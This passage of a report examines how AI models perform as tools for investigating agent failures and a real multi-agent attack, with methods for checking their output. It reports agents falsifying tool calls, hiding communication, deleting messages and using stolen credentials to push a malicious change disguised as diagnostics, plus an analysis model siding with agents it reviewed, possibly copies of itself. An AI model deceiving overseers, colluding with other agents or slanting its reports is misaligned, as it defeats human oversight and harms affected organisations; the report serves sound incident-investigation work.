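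A low score can likewise mean that the model and the labelers used different definitions of the decisive step. When Naagarajan and Streif told another model, Mistral-Small-24B, that the label marked the point of giving up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. *AgentAtlas* (2026) suggests that near misses occur because some models name the result that revealed an error, while the label marks the decision that caused it. An investigator should therefore tell the tool exactly which step to look for.

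Sometimes there is no single correct answer to which step caused a failure. Rahman and colleagues found no clear turning point in about 43% of failed runs. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and could confirm a step that put the goal out of reach in only 11.1% of them. A tool that always names one step will therefore misstate the cause of some of these failures. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers an expert-labelled benchmark that allows more than one perspective on the same failure.

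Benchmarks also tend to use cleaner records than investigators get. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) started with 1,890 runs that contained errors and kept 1,000, partly to avoid logs with missing records or incomplete tool results. Rahman and colleagues also left runs with missing steps out of Traverse. An investigator can't discard a damaged log if it belongs to the run that caused the harm. But investigators often ask narrower questions, such as where the agent first read the API key, and answering these should be easier than finding an unspecified mistake.

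### What went wrong in METR's analysis

Wijk and colleagues describe in detail how these tools performed in a real incident. Models did the great majority of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free access, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI raised the researchers' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits.

One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early draft of a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An open-ended search for interesting behaviour produced many claims that did not hold up, although it also found some real conflicts between agents.

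The searches could also miss a whole type of behaviour. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. After the researchers came across some examples in follow-up work, they added a search for tampering, which led them to at least 96 cases. The search for communication also missed some undisclosed communication between agents, which turned up in the search for deleted messages.

More troubling, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Other agents in the group had given their approval on the message board, and when the researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, it cited that approval as a reason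 the first might have overstated the problem.

This bias is harder to detect than an invented fact, because each sentence of the summary may be accurate. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have made their anecdotes too charitable to the agents, or made the agents seem more capable and organized than they were.

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers were using the model to investigate other copies of itself. They could not rule out that it had lied or slanted its analysis, particularly since reading the transcripts might have prompted it to cooperate with the agents in them. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident they would have noticed them. Using another developer's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but might have required OpenAI to share confidential transcripts with a competitor.

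The researchers believe a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that without the models, they could not have done a comparable investigation in the time available.

### Hugging Face's experience

Hugging Face gives a more favourable account. Analysis agents used its attack log to build the timeline, list the affected credentials, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

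Hugging Face first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it. Wijk and colleagues also had trouble with filters at first, but OpenAI could switch them off.

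The refund transcript contains no attack commands, so filters would be less likely to block it. But it may contain customer records, so the company might still prefer to analyze it on its own machines.

### Comparing the two accounts

Hugging Face's disclosure reported how much time the tools saved but gave no error rate, and its "days" is an estimate of how long the work usually takes. Wijk and colleagues reported the tools' mistakes but could list only the ones they had caught. Neither team compared its result with a full reconstruction by people, so nobody knows what share of the important events either analysis missed or got wrong.

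The tasks were also different, which may well be why the tools worked better for Hugging Face. Anyone can look up whether a credential appears in a log, but deciding whether an agent meant to deceive someone requires judgement.

Some errors would also have done Hugging Face little harm. If the model wrongly listed a credential as stolen, the company would replace it unnecessarily. The company also began replacing other secrets as a precaution, in case the model had missed a stolen one. There is no similar precaution for a customer file that the attacker read and the model overlooked.

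### Checks that help

**Random samples.** An investigator who reads only the passages a tool has flagged will find its false alarms but none of its misses. The sample should therefore include passages the tool dismissed. If a person reads n of these at random and finds nothing relevant, the share of relevant passages among the dismissed ones is probably below

3/n,

with 95% confidence. For 100 passages the limit is 3%, which could still be a lot. If the tool had dismissed 1,000 whole transcripts, up to 30 of them could matter.

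Tools can also be more useful for finding patterns across many runs than for analyzing single runs. The three methods Zhang and colleagues tested were often wrong about individual Magentic-One failures, but all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. Combining results this way works only if the errors aren't all biased in the same direction, so it would not correct a bias like GPT-5.6 Sol's.

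Rahman and colleagues had two models classify the same mistakes and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full agreement. The models scored 0.66 on ten broad families of mistakes but only 0.30 on the detailed categories. The researchers therefore drew conclusions only from the broad families, and gave a range where the two models' rates differed. Both models came from Google's Gemini family, so they may make some of the same errors, which kappa would count as agreement.

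Asking the same model again is a weaker check. *TRAJDEBUG* reports that the majority answer from asking one model 40 times identified the exact critical step in only 29.56% of runs. In the review of the malicious code change, GPT-5.6 Sol's second answer was worse than its first.

An investigator can estimate how often a tool detects events by planting known events in copies of transcripts and counting how many the tool finds. If it finds 16 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. METR did something similar when it tested its reconstructed times against known times that had been hidden. No comparable test measured how well the tools recognized deception. Planted events may be more obvious than real ones, so the estimate can be too high. The investigator also has to keep the altered copies separate from the evidence.

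Every claim in a machine-written report should cite the transcript and step it relies on and quote the relevant text. Ordinary software, rather than another model, can then confirm that the quotation appears at that step. Wijk and colleagues built such a check into their timeline. It accepted a time only if it came from a suitable tool call and its result, not from any text that looked like a date. Such links would quickly expose many invented details, but not a misleading summary of real ones. For the malicious code change, a person would still have to read the passage and see that the "temporary diagnostics" label was false.
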